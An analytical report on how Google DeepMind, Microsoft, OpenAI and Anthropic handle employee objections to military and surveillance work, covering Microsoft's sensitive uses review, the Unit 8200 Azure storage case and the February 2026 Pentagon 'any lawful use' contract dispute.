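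This was the clearest concession that staff won in 2026, but it did not change the Pentagon contract. It came within about two weeks of Liguori's departure and within days of the Washington Post's report, whereas months of private messages and petitions had produced nothing comparable. Google gave up little, because it might never have been able to carry out the legal threat it dropped. Staff with older contracts have to rely on the executive's assurance, and Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that they want Google to delete the clause from their contracts too. The change for new hires covers only the period after they leave, so an engineer who joins DeepMind now still has to resign before she can criticize a contract in public.

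## Microsoft's sensitive uses review and the Unit 8200 case

Since 2019, Microsoft has had a formal procedure for questioning proposed uses of AI, called the sensitive uses review, whereas Google staff mostly objected to contracts through petitions and private messages. Microsoft's reviewers have turned down at least one police request. But according to an investigation by the Guardian and two partners, the procedure did not stop Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, from storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services in September 2025, four months after announcing that it had found no evidence of a breach.

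### How the review works

Microsoft staff must report an AI project for review if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* gives examples such as software that decides which patients get care first, safety alarms in factories, and camera systems in public places that could restrict the right to assemble. Because the test includes misuse, a seller cannot avoid review by citing the customer's stated purpose.

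According to Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, an employee, often a seller dealing with a customer, enters a project in a central tool if they think it meets the test. The tool sends the case to a local Responsible AI Champ, an employee who links colleagues with the central governance teams.

The champ works with the Office of Responsible AI and the project team to establish the facts and assess the likely effects on individuals and society. They also look through past cases, and if reviewers have already given guidance on a similar one, the champ can apply it. This saves time and should make it harder for a persuasive sales team to get a different answer. A case with no precedent, or one that needs more expertise, goes to the Sensitive Uses Working Group of the Aether Committee, Microsoft's internal advisory body on AI ethics.

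The working group recommends ways to reduce the risk, such as technical changes, staff training or a narrower project. Sometimes it advises a team not to go ahead. It can pass a difficult case to the full committee, which advises the Senior Leadership Team. The Senior Leadership Team decides cases that are both new and high-impact.

By 2025 Microsoft said it had a standing team of specialists in fields including engineering, law, social science and international relations. A Sensitive Uses Panel of experts from elsewhere in the company helps with complex cases. Reviews now end in requirements for the product team, which are often stricter than the company's general AI rules. So the review seems to be binding on ordinary product teams but only advisory for the most senior executives, who would probably make the final decision on a large military contract.

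The reviewers ask what harm a use could do, so they can consider a policy objection. But the procedure is set up for people submitting cases they are working on, and someone who has only heard about a deal may not know enough to fill in the form. The review also covers only AI, so a contract for storage alone could fall outside it.

### Three requests for facial recognition

Microsoft's training page describes a law enforcement agency that wanted to use facial recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee submitted all three uses. The champ discussed them with the account teams and the customer, then sent them all to the working group because each met at least one trigger.

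The working group decided that Microsoft would not support the traffic stops. It judged the use premature because neither the technology nor the arrangements around it were good enough to prevent serious harm when the system made a mistake. A false match could lead to a wrongful arrest, and Microsoft cites research showing that such systems misidentify women and minorities more often. Microsoft explained its concerns to the agency, which dropped the idea.

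The group approved a proof of concept for both prison uses on the condition that people kept control of the system, the agency trained the staff who used it, and the two sides exchanged feedback. The agency also had to come back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else.

A reviewer who can only accept or reject a whole customer will be under pressure to accept. The working group divided the request into uses, so it could refuse the most dangerous one and still leave the sales team with some business. It could do this because the agency, unlike a buyer on "any lawful use" terms, had said what it wanted to do.

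The example comes from Microsoft's own training material, which gives no date or customer name and does not say whether the prison trial became a permanent system. The material also describes the rejected use in two ways, first as checking a driver's identity and later as looking for "persons of interest" during stops. Looking for suspects is much more intrusive, so it is not entirely clear what the group refused. Since the customer gave way, the case doesn't show what Microsoft would have done if a valuable client had insisted.

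### What the case numbers leave out

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 1,900 submissions to the review since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. Of these recent cases, more than 30% involved AI agents or similar systems that act with some autonomy, and nearly 30% involved custom products. The 2025 edition's account of the programme gives no total for 2024 but reports that 77% of that year's cases involved generative AI and that more came from health and life sciences than from any other field.

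Neither account gives the number of projects the reviewers refused, changed or approved unchanged. Microsoft also leaves out how long a review takes and how often senior executives overrode a recommendation. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the 450 cases a year involved serious debate rather than routine paperwork.

Microsoft's figures for custom products reveal little about contested contracts. Custom products made up 30% of the 450 cases, or about 135. Microsoft says that nearly 21% of these concerned healthcare and life sciences and 10% financial services, or about 28 and 14 cases. It does not name the fields of the other custom projects, which number over 90, so police, military and intelligence customers could account for most of them or none.

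The longer case studies in the 2025 report cover products that Microsoft later released. For Smart Impression, a tool that drafts part of a radiologist's report, the developers left the feature off by default and required a radiologist to approve each draft before it entered a patient's record. For the voice version of Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, the developers added a filter to stop it from mimicking a particular person. These changes were useful, but almost nobody wanted to ban the products, so the cases are little evidence of how the same reviewers would handle a weapons contract.

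### Staff protests and the May 2025 review

In 2024 Microsoft employees founded No Azure for Apartheid, named after the company's cloud platform, to campaign against Microsoft's contracts with Israel (The National, 2026). The group objected on policy grounds and wanted Microsoft to cut all ties with the Israeli military and government, but press reports about the war in Gaza also suggested possible violations of Microsoft's terms.

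Microsoft reviewed the possible violations internally and hired an outside firm to do more fact-finding. Together they interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. In May 2025 the company announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service or AI code of conduct (Microsoft, 2025).

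Microsoft acknowledged in the statement that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or the Israeli government's cloud operations with other providers. Fortune noted that the company did not name the outside firm or release the firm's report, so employees could not check the conclusion themselves.

Many did not. At Microsoft's annual developer conference that month, an engineer interrupted chief executive Satya Nadella's speech to accuse the company of helping to kill Palestinians. In July, 60 investors holding $80 million of shares asked Microsoft to review how it monitored customers who misused its AI.

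### What the Guardian and its partners reported

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published a joint investigation with two Israeli-Palestinian outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. The reporters had interviewed 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian had obtained leaked Microsoft documents. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* traces the project to a meeting in late 2021 between Nadella and Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200. Sariel wanted to store more intelligence than the military's own servers could hold.

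Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit, at times daily, to build a segregated area within Azure. The project expanded the unit's storage capacity from the calls of tens of thousands of suspects to those of millions of people, and sources described the target as "a million calls an hour". Three Israeli intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks.

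By July 2025, according to the leaked documents, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not establish how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Microsoft had expected the partnership with the unit to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

Microsoft said it had never known of anyone using its services to surveil civilians or collect their calls. A spokesperson said the work with the unit was about cybersecurity and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. The leaked documents do not rule out this defence, at least for headquarters, because the accounts of the meeting do not mention Palestinians and no document seems to state the project's final purpose. One intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had clearer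 hints and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out," since the executives knew the unit was running out of space for audio files.

Some of the Microsoft staff on the project had served in Unit 8200. They were among those best placed to recognize a problem, but perhaps also among the least likely to report a former employer. Anyone else at Microsoft would have struggled to learn enough to object.

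The sensitive uses review might not have helped even if someone had thought of it. Storing phone calls does not require AI, and although the unit's project may also have used AI, a seller could easily have treated it as a large storage order. Microsoft's published accounts of its two investigations do not mention a sensitive uses review of the work.

### Fifty days to a decision

On 15 August Microsoft announced a second inquiry, saying that the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations". Microsoft hired the US law firm Covington & Burling to investigate a possible violation of its terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Covington worked with an outside technical consultancy.

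The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which carries the Guardian's report, says that Microsoft told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated its terms. On 25 September, 50 days after the Guardian's original article, Smith told staff that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services. The evidence, which included the defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, supported "elements" of the original article, but Smith did not say which elements remained unproven.

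Microsoft acted on interim evidence, before Covington had finished its investigation. It published the final summary more than eight months later, on 4 June 2026, and the factual findings had not changed. Acting early was sensible, because waiting for a complete investigation gives a customer who is breaking the rules several more months to do so.

Even so, Unit 8200 acted faster than Microsoft. According to GeekWire, the Guardian reported that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the Guardian's questions. Microsoft's decision ended its own part in the project but probably did little for the people whose calls the unit had recorded. An immediate freeze might have kept the data in place, but it would have meant cutting off a defence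 ministry based on an untested newspaper report.

Microsoft's contract with the ministry was on standard commercial terms, which let it disable services after a breach, an option Google may lack. Microsoft had bid for Project Nimbus and lost because, according to the Guardian, as reported by GeekWire, it would not accept all of Israel's demands. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* says that Google and Amazon are believed to have accepted terms that make it hard for them to cancel unilaterally. If so, Google might not have acted on the same evidence.

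The September decision affected only some of the ministry's services. Microsoft kept supplying the ministry with other products and protecting Israel against cyberattacks. The campaign called the decision "an unprecedented, but insufficient, win" and said it was possible only because of sustained pressure.

*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), argues instead that outside journalism and the legal review triggered Microsoft's actions, not staff criticism or whistleblowing. The sequence mostly supports this view. More than a year of employee protest had led to a review that cleared the company, while one detailed article led to a cut-off in 50 days. But the article drew on leaked Microsoft documents, so the cut-off also depended on a leak. Staff pressure had also helped bring about the May review, which made the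 later allegations far more embarrassing.

### The dismissals of August 2025

Protests continued while Covington was working. On 20 August police arrested 20 people, including some current and former employees, during a demonstration on Microsoft's campus in Redmond, Washington. Six days later protesters occupied Smith's office and livestreamed the sit-in. LeadDev reports that police arrested seven people there, including software engineers Anna Hattle and Riki Fameli. The other five were former employees or people from outside the company.

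Microsoft dismissed Hattle and Fameli by voicemail, according to the campaign. The National's *Microsoft fires four workers after protests against its ties to Israel* (2025) reports that the next day the campaign named two more dismissed employees, Nisreen Jaradat and Julius Shan. Wccftech reports that the company had already fired people who interrupted its 50th anniversary event.

CTech reported that after what Microsoft called a break-in at its executive offices, a company spokesperson attributed dismissals to "serious breaches of company policies and our code of conduct." Microsoft also said the recent demonstrations had "created significant safety concerns." Dawn quoted Hattle's reply that the protesters were there because the company was giving Israel the tools to commit genocide while "gaslighting and misdirecting its own workers about this reality."

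Microsoft's explanation is strongest for the two engineers who joined the sit-in at Smith's office. Jaradat and Shan had joined protests on company property, but neither was arrested at the sit-in, so employees might reasonably have wondered which kinds of protest would get them fired. Whether labour law protects any of this conduct is a separate question.

Company officials called the campaign a distraction from the investigation and from talking with employees. They had a point, since the sit-in took place only 11 days after Microsoft announced the inquiry. But the protesters had already waited for one investigation, which had found nothing. Microsoft could have made the second wait easier by promising a date for interim findings and naming someone to answer staff questions.

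Within a month, Microsoft fired four employees who opposed its Israeli contracts and then confirmed part of the reporting they had cited. The company dismissed them for how they protested rather than for what they alleged. But a cautious colleague might still conclude that an anonymous message to a journalist was safer and more effective than anything she could do inside the company.

### Why the May review missed it

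| | May 2025 review | Covington inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | Concerns from staff and the public about media reports | The Guardian's article of 6 August |
| Main question | Had anyone used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza, or had the ministry broken Microsoft's terms? | Was a military unit storing calls obtained through mass surveillance? |
| Who investigated | Microsoft and an unnamed outside firm | Covington & Burling, a technical consultancy and Microsoft |
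| Evidence Microsoft described | Interviews with dozens of employees, and documents | Financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages |
| Result | No evidence of harm or a breach | Evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report |

The Guardian's reporting let Covington's investigators start with one unit, one kind of data and servers in one country, whereas the May investigators had to search a large commercial relationship for any sign of harm. Such a broad search can easily fail, because a storage bill does not show that an officer later used a recording to choose a target.

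That does not fully excuse the earlier result, because Microsoft had also said in May that it found no breach of its terms. The limits on its visibility that it disclosed do not explain the mistake either, because they applied to customers' own servers and other companies' clouds, and the data was in Azure, in a Microsoft data centre.

After the August article, senior Microsoft executives worried that some Israel-based employees might have concealed what they knew about Unit 8200 when questioned for the earlier review, according to a Guardian report excerpted by Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. A review that relies heavily on interviews can fail if the few people who know the most withhold information. Emails and financial records are harder to conceal, which may be why Microsoft emphasized them in its next review.

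An employee could have withheld information without being dishonest. Some Microsoft staff outside the United States hold security clearances from foreign governments, which might bar them from telling American headquarters what a military customer was doing. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the inquiry also considered whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties between Microsoft and the military. Microsoft has not said publicly that anyone lied to its investigators.

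Microsoft's rule against reading customers' content limited what it could learn. The company could count the terabytes a customer was storing but couldn't tell whether they held wiretaps or payroll records, so it needed help. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting because some of the newspaper's outside sources had information that Microsoft could not access. He presented the rule as a general principle for "this type of investigation", so it presumably applied in May too and can't explain why the results differed.

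The rule against opening customers' files is worth keeping in some form. A cloud provider that opened them whenever a newspaper accused a customer would soon lose hospitals and banks, and would itself be conducting surveillance. But the rule also means that Microsoft often can't detect the mass surveillance it bans. Its investigators still don't know exactly what Unit 8200 stored, because neither they nor Covington looked at the files.

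This makes employees who work with a customer especially valuable sources. An engineer who has sat in planning meetings may know what the files are without opening them. Microsoft needed a way for that engineer to tell headquarters before going to a reporter, and it introduced one in November.

### The Trusted Technology Review form

In November 2025 Microsoft added a report type called Trusted Technology Review to its Integrity Portal, the website where staff already reported workplace misconduct, legal problems and security issues. Any employee can file a report, anonymously if they wish, by selecting that type and describing the concern. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the Trusted Technology group, which runs the portal, follows up on each report and passes information to other teams where appropriate. The company's usual confidentiality and non-retaliation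 policies apply.

The form covers only suspected violations of Microsoft's policies on developing or deploying technology, but the employee does not have to prove a violation. An engineer who suspected in 2023 that Unit 8200 was storing civilians' calls could have used such a form, because that practice was against Microsoft's terms.

Microsoft's two procedures do not cover an objection to selling to a lawful customer. One would not help a member of No Azure for Apartheid who thinks the company should not sell to the Israeli military at all, unless she could point to a broken policy. She could try the other, the sensitive uses review, but only for a particular AI project and probably only if she worked on it.

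Microsoft has published few details about what happens after someone submits a report. Its published descriptions include no deadline for an answer and no appeal process. They also leave out whether the Trusted Technology group can pause a deployment while it investigates, and who decides when the group and a sales executive disagree. Microsoft discussed its September decision with the Israeli ministry and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. An employee whose report the group rejects has no published right to a similar discussion.

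Security clearances could also prevent staff from using the form. If Israeli law forbids an engineer from describing a classified project to headquarters, doing so would still be illegal even if Microsoft promised her anonymity. She could perhaps report that something was wrong without saying what, but an investigator could do little with that.

### Five steps, and little data

Microsoft kept investigating its Israeli business after the September decision. Globes reports that a team from the company travelled to Israel in the spring of 2026 to examine the department that sold to the defence ministry. The team wanted to know whether local managers had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's products. The head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, then left after four years in the post. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left, and Microsoft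 France temporarily took over the subsidiary.

Microsoft publicly announced only that Haimovich was stepping down, and praised the subsidiary's growth. It declined to comment on the Globes report. The group No Azure for Apartheid accused Microsoft of trying to hide its actions. If the report is right, the governance managers' departures matter as much as Haimovich's, because their job included checking the sales staff and they may have failed to warn headquarters.

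Around the same time, several rights groups wrote to Microsoft asking it to publish its findings. One of them, the digital rights group EFF, also wanted it to suspend business tied to serious abuses. Microsoft responded to some of this pressure in June 2026 with a short summary of the Covington inquiry, though not the firm's report, and it did not mention the departures in Israel. The summary lists five follow-up steps:

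- strengthen the review of national security deals before signing
- examine how the company oversees employees' security clearances outside the United States
- review its policies on acceptable use and national security periodically, including when a project changes or a conflict breaks out
- give employees clearer guidance on those policies and on how to escalate questions
- provide more ways to raise concerns, starting with the Trusted Technology Review form

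The work on clearances addresses the most likely cause of the failure in May. Microsoft says it will follow each country's laws but give employees clearer guidance and communicate more clearly with the governments involved. That may not be enough, because if staff cannot legally tell headquarters what a project is for, headquarters has to accept or refuse it without knowing. Microsoft could refuse all such projects or require someone on its central review team to hold the clearance too, but it does not commit to either in the summary.

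A better review before signing might have caught the Unit 8200 project in 2021 if the reviewers had asked why an intelligence agency needed so much audio storage. Periodic reviews would help catch contracts that are harmless when Microsoft signs them but change later. Enthusiasm within the Israeli military for storing Gaza surveillance data in the cloud grew after October 2023, according to an intelligence officer quoted by +972 Magazine. By then the unit had been using Azure for over a year, so a review limited to new contracts would have missed the change.

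Most of these steps were unfinished in June 2026. Microsoft wrote that it was "well underway" with changes to pre-contract review, was "taking a closer look" at clearances and was still improving its training. The reporting form was already in use, and the company planned to cover it in its next annual training.

Seven months after the form's launch, however, the summary did not say how many employees had used the form, what they had reported or whether Microsoft had changed any deployment as a result. The 2026 transparency report mentions that Microsoft updated its whistleblower policy to cover AI concerns, but also doesn't give the number of people who came forward. Microsoft could publish these totals without identifying anyone. For now, employees deciding whether to trust the form have only the company's assurance that somebody will follow up.

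In December 2025, Microsoft shareholders rejected a proposal that would have required the company to assess whether its human rights checks worked, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use*. The Israeli defence ministry's main contract with Microsoft may be the next test of those checks. Globes reported in May that the contract was due for renewal at the end of 2026 and that both sides wanted to continue on a smaller scale, mostly with simple products such as desktop software. The ministry had already moved much of its cloud work to Amazon and Google.

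## OpenAI and Anthropic: concern policies and the Pentagon terms

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published procedures for staff who think the company is taking a dangerous risk with AI. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted both companies to accept "any lawful use" terms. Anthropic refused, and the government blacklisted it. OpenAI signed, then reworded its contract three days later after an outcry. OpenAI employees had protested in an open letter and on social media. Press accounts from those days do not mention anyone using the company's reporting procedure.

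### The exit agreements and the "right to warn" letter

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars for an early employee. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. The company then began releasing former employees from it. But people who fear such a clause keep quiet, so the lack of enforcement is poor evidence of how many people it silenced.

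On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding vested pay
- to set up an anonymous route for raising risks with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization
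- to let staff raise risks in public, provided they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee that included board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It had opened the hotline that April, before the Vox report and the letter. But a hotline was little use to people who thought their contracts forbade them to speak. In July, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of barring employees from talking to regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements the same month, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety.

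OpenAI has still not granted the fourth request. In a note accompanying its current policy, OpenAI (2026) tells current and former staff that they may make legally protected disclosures but must otherwise keep trade secrets confidential, and cites national security as a reason. Most companies would refuse the request because it would let each employee judge when the internal routes had failed.

### How OpenAI handles a concern

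AIWI, the whistleblowers' group, sent OpenAI detailed criticism of its 2024 policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the January 2026 version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. That version covers contractors and interns as well as employees, and it separates misconduct from AI safety concerns.

OpenAI employees can report misconduct to a manager, human resources, the legal or compliance team, security investigators, or the hotline, now called the Integrity Line. OpenAI may tell the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious enough. It may also contact the employee 30 to 45 days after some investigations, including those into retaliation, to ask whether anyone has retaliated against them.

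OpenAI prefers that staff raise AI safety concerns in ordinary meetings about research and launches, because judging such concerns takes a lot of context. Anyone who finds that uncomfortable, or has tried it without success, can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line. Compliance can then choose whether to pass the concern to an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the policy, this process is not a formal investigation.

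Someone who reports through the Integrity Line can stay anonymous and still exchange messages with Compliance. OpenAI says it cannot use the line's metadata to identify who made the report.

An objection to a lawful military contract could fit OpenAI's definition of an AI safety concern, which includes any risk of harm to third parties or society from its technology. But the policy's examples are about models and launches (unsafe outputs, weak safeguards, gaps in testing), and none mentions a customer. The October 2024 version (OpenAI, 2024) had a separate heading for "concerns about business or policy decisions", which would have covered an engineer's objection to a sale. The current version drops that heading and lists "a business or policy decision" among the findings Compliance can use to end a review, though the practical difference may be small.

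However, the list of misconduct that staff should report includes media leaks. If an employee gives up on the Integrity Line and takes her concern to a journalist, a colleague can use the same line to report her.

### How Anthropic handles a breach of its safety policy

Anthropic's published process is narrower and concerns breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The current version, dated 8 July 2026, deals mainly with chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, and the automation of AI research.

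Anthropic staff can report a suspected breach anonymously or under their own names. They can take it to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The choice matters because the officer also approves model releases and could end up judging a complaint about their own work. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and keep a record of each report and its findings, but sets no deadline for the investigation.

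Anthropic's board gets a quarterly update on these reports, whether or not investigators have confirmed them. If investigators confirm a breach that involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may tell the public. So Anthropic's executives, unlike OpenAI's, cannot keep an unconfirmed report from the board.

The scaling officer also reviews major contracts, but only for consistency with the scaling policy. A contract to help a government agency watch the country's own citizens could pass that review, because mass surveillance is not among the policy's main subjects. Anthropic describes two other channels on its transparency page: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. An engineer could use the forum to object to a sale, but the page includes no requirement that anyone respond.

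| | OpenAI, misconduct | OpenAI, AI safety concern | Anthropic, breach of scaling policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, security or the Integrity Line | Colleagues first, then Compliance or the Integrity Line | Scaling officer or an executive outside that officer's team |
| Can it be anonymous? | Yes | Yes, through the Integrity Line | Yes |
| Does the board see it? | Audit Committee, if the company thinks it serious enough | Safety and Security Committee, if Compliance escalates it | Quarterly updates, and prompt notice of a confirmed material risk |
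| Does it cover a lawful but disputed deal? | No, unless the deal breaks a company rule | Possibly, but Compliance can close it as a business decision | Only if the deal breaches the policy |

When Anthropic first published its reporting rules, AIWI pointed out that they were explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy and that the company's rules for other misconduct were still private. In February 2026 Anthropic added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help an employee who has a suspicion but doesn't want to accuse anybody.

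Anthropic also shares more information with its staff than most companies do. It publishes regular Risk Reports explaining why it thinks its models are safe enough to use, and expects employees who see the full text to object if the public version hides too much. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance could read the unredacted reports. Anthropic now promises them only to at least 200 employees and gives the others a lightly redacted version, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material. Those reasons are plausible, but fewer people can now compare the public version with the full text.

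### Anthropic refuses the terms

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and through a partnership with the data company Palantir it became the first large commercial AI developer whose models the Pentagon approved for use. In early 2026 the department demanded access to Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted the contract to prohibit using them for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that launch strikes without direct human oversight.

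The dispute over surveillance was partly about data that anyone can buy. Brokers sell phone locations and fitness app records, and an agency with a capable model could combine them into profiles of millions of people without a warrant. It is unclear whether this is legal. The Atlantic reported that Anthropic's insistence on ruling out such profiling was one of the main reasons the talks collapsed. An "any lawful use" clause favours the customer on such questions, because the customer's own lawyers decide what is lawful.

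On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that keeps a supplier's products out of defence work.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to the Pentagon terms himself, so no employee had to raise the objection with him. The case therefore didn't test Anthropic's channels for staff concerns. They would be tested if Amodei wanted a contract that his researchers didn't want.

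### OpenAI signs within hours

That week Altman said publicly that he shared Amodei's limits, and some OpenAI employees tried to hold him to it. By the 27th, more than 200 people from Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Gizmodo counted 96 OpenAI signatories before the company announced its deal. The signatories asked their leaders to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands on both points.

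Altman had been negotiating his own contract with the Pentagon. On Friday afternoon he told a company-wide meeting that an agreement was emerging, and he announced it a few hours later, as Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*. Those few hours were too short for any review. Turner's proposed timetable for assessing a Google contract is quick for such a procedure, and it takes 14 business days.

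At the Friday meeting, Altman told staff that OpenAI would build its own "safety stack", meaning the filters and controls around the model, and that the government would not force the model to do something it refused to do. He said the government was also willing to put OpenAI's red lines in the contract, including one on autonomous weapons. The next day the company published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), using the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The contract allowed "all lawful purposes". Its limit on autonomous weapons was weaker than what staff had been told, because it barred the system from independently directing them only where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control.

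OpenAI argued that a later change in the law would not loosen the terms, because the contract listed specific surveillance laws and weapons rules as they stood at the time. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, agreed that the text seemed to tie the department to existing interpretations of surveillance law, but wrote that nothing in it stopped the department from changing its own weapons policy.

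OpenAI also relied on technical controls. It kept the model in the cloud, where it said nobody could build the model into a drone, and kept the right to run and update the filters. It said engineers with security clearances would stay involved. On paper, this gives OpenAI more control than Google obtained in April, when Google agreed to adjust its filters at the government's request.

### The weekend and the new clause

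Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI on keeping models in line with human intentions, wrote on X that the company had accepted "all lawful purposes" and added "window dressing". Altman took questions on X on Saturday night and conceded that the deal "was definitely rushed". In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, Kahn (2026) thought that executives' posts that weekend were partly meant to calm their own staff.

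Asked in that session about agencies that buy data on Americans, Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, replied that "we can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets". Soon after, on Monday, 2 March, OpenAI announced a clause meant to provide that protection. The original text had mentioned only "private information". The revised version rules out "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans at home, including with commercially acquired personal data. The company also said the department had affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement.

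Altman explained the change in a memo to employees and then posted it publicly. "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday," he wrote. He said he had been trying to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry, but that the result "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The two sides had not yet formally signed the new language, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Under OpenAI's targets, an employee who reported misconduct on Friday evening could have expected an acknowledgement by Tuesday, the day after Altman announced the new clause. Posting on X was therefore a better way for employees to try to influence the wording that weekend.

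### Staff, customers and the press

Employees, customers, journalists and lawyers all criticized the deal over the same three days, and Altman has not said which of them made him reopen it. The details of the revision are more useful than its timing for working out whose criticism did.

Concern about purchased data came mostly from outside OpenAI. The Atlantic had reported Anthropic's fight over it, and sceptics pressed OpenAI's executives about it on Saturday. The revision addressed this gap. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in a statement quoted by TechRadar that it had become clear over the weekend that the first text left "legitimate questions unanswered" about legal surveillance. The staff letter had asked for limits on both surveillance and autonomous killing, but the weapons clause stayed as it was. It would be odd for Altman to address only the surveillance request and not mention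 the other if employees had been the only source of pressure.

Still, the staff surely affected how fast he moved. He apologized in a memo to them, and hundreds of people whom rival laboratories would gladly hire were upset at the time. One of them, the research scientist Aidan McLaughlin, told followers on X that the contract had not been worth signing, and the post got almost half a million views. McLaughlin also said he was proud to work somewhere that let people speak their minds, and he was right that such openness is unusual. Most of the Google employees who described their protest to reporters that spring stayed anonymous.

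Some OpenAI customers were leaving, or at least trying competitors. Claude overtook ChatGPT for the first time as the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. That is a real sign of anger, but downloading the app is free, and a week of front-page news about Anthropic would have increased Claude's downloads anyway. In its published explanations, OpenAI referred to unanswered questions about surveillance and did not mention lost users.

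Altman could reopen a signed contract because the Pentagon had just expelled the supplier of its approved AI models and needed OpenAI, the obvious replacement. He went to Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, and the two agreed on new wording within days. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", so the department may not have thought it was giving up much. Companies usually lose bargaining power when they sign, but OpenAI's critics happened to object during a short period when the Pentagon had few alternatives.

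### What critics made of the new wording

Bullock called the surveillance language "a significant improvement" but noted that it did nothing about autonomous weapons. Others thought the qualifiers undid the improvement. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that "intentionally" was "the get out of jail free card". Intelligence agencies have long collected Americans' messages "incidentally" while targeting foreigners, and have called the practice lawful. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) also points out that the published text does not define "tracking", "surveillance" or "monitoring".

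Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the department would consider it surveillance to build dossiers on citizens from commercial databases. He also did not believe that the contract excluded the NSA. Carson is not a neutral critic, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, and The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright. These interests do not affect the merits of their complaint that outsiders cannot check the contract. OpenAI has published excerpts and says that government rules forbid it to release the rest because the system is classified. Mulligan first promised a fuller explanation of the terms, then told a questioner on X that she was not obliged to share contract language.

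Some OpenAI staff proposed that independent lawyers read the whole contract and give concerned employees their analysis, according to Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety at the company, publicly asked for independent counsel to analyse the new clause. The request was modest, since OpenAI would only have had to pay the lawyers and face some embarrassment if they found a gap in the contract. Employees would have had a better basis for trusting the contract than Altman's word.

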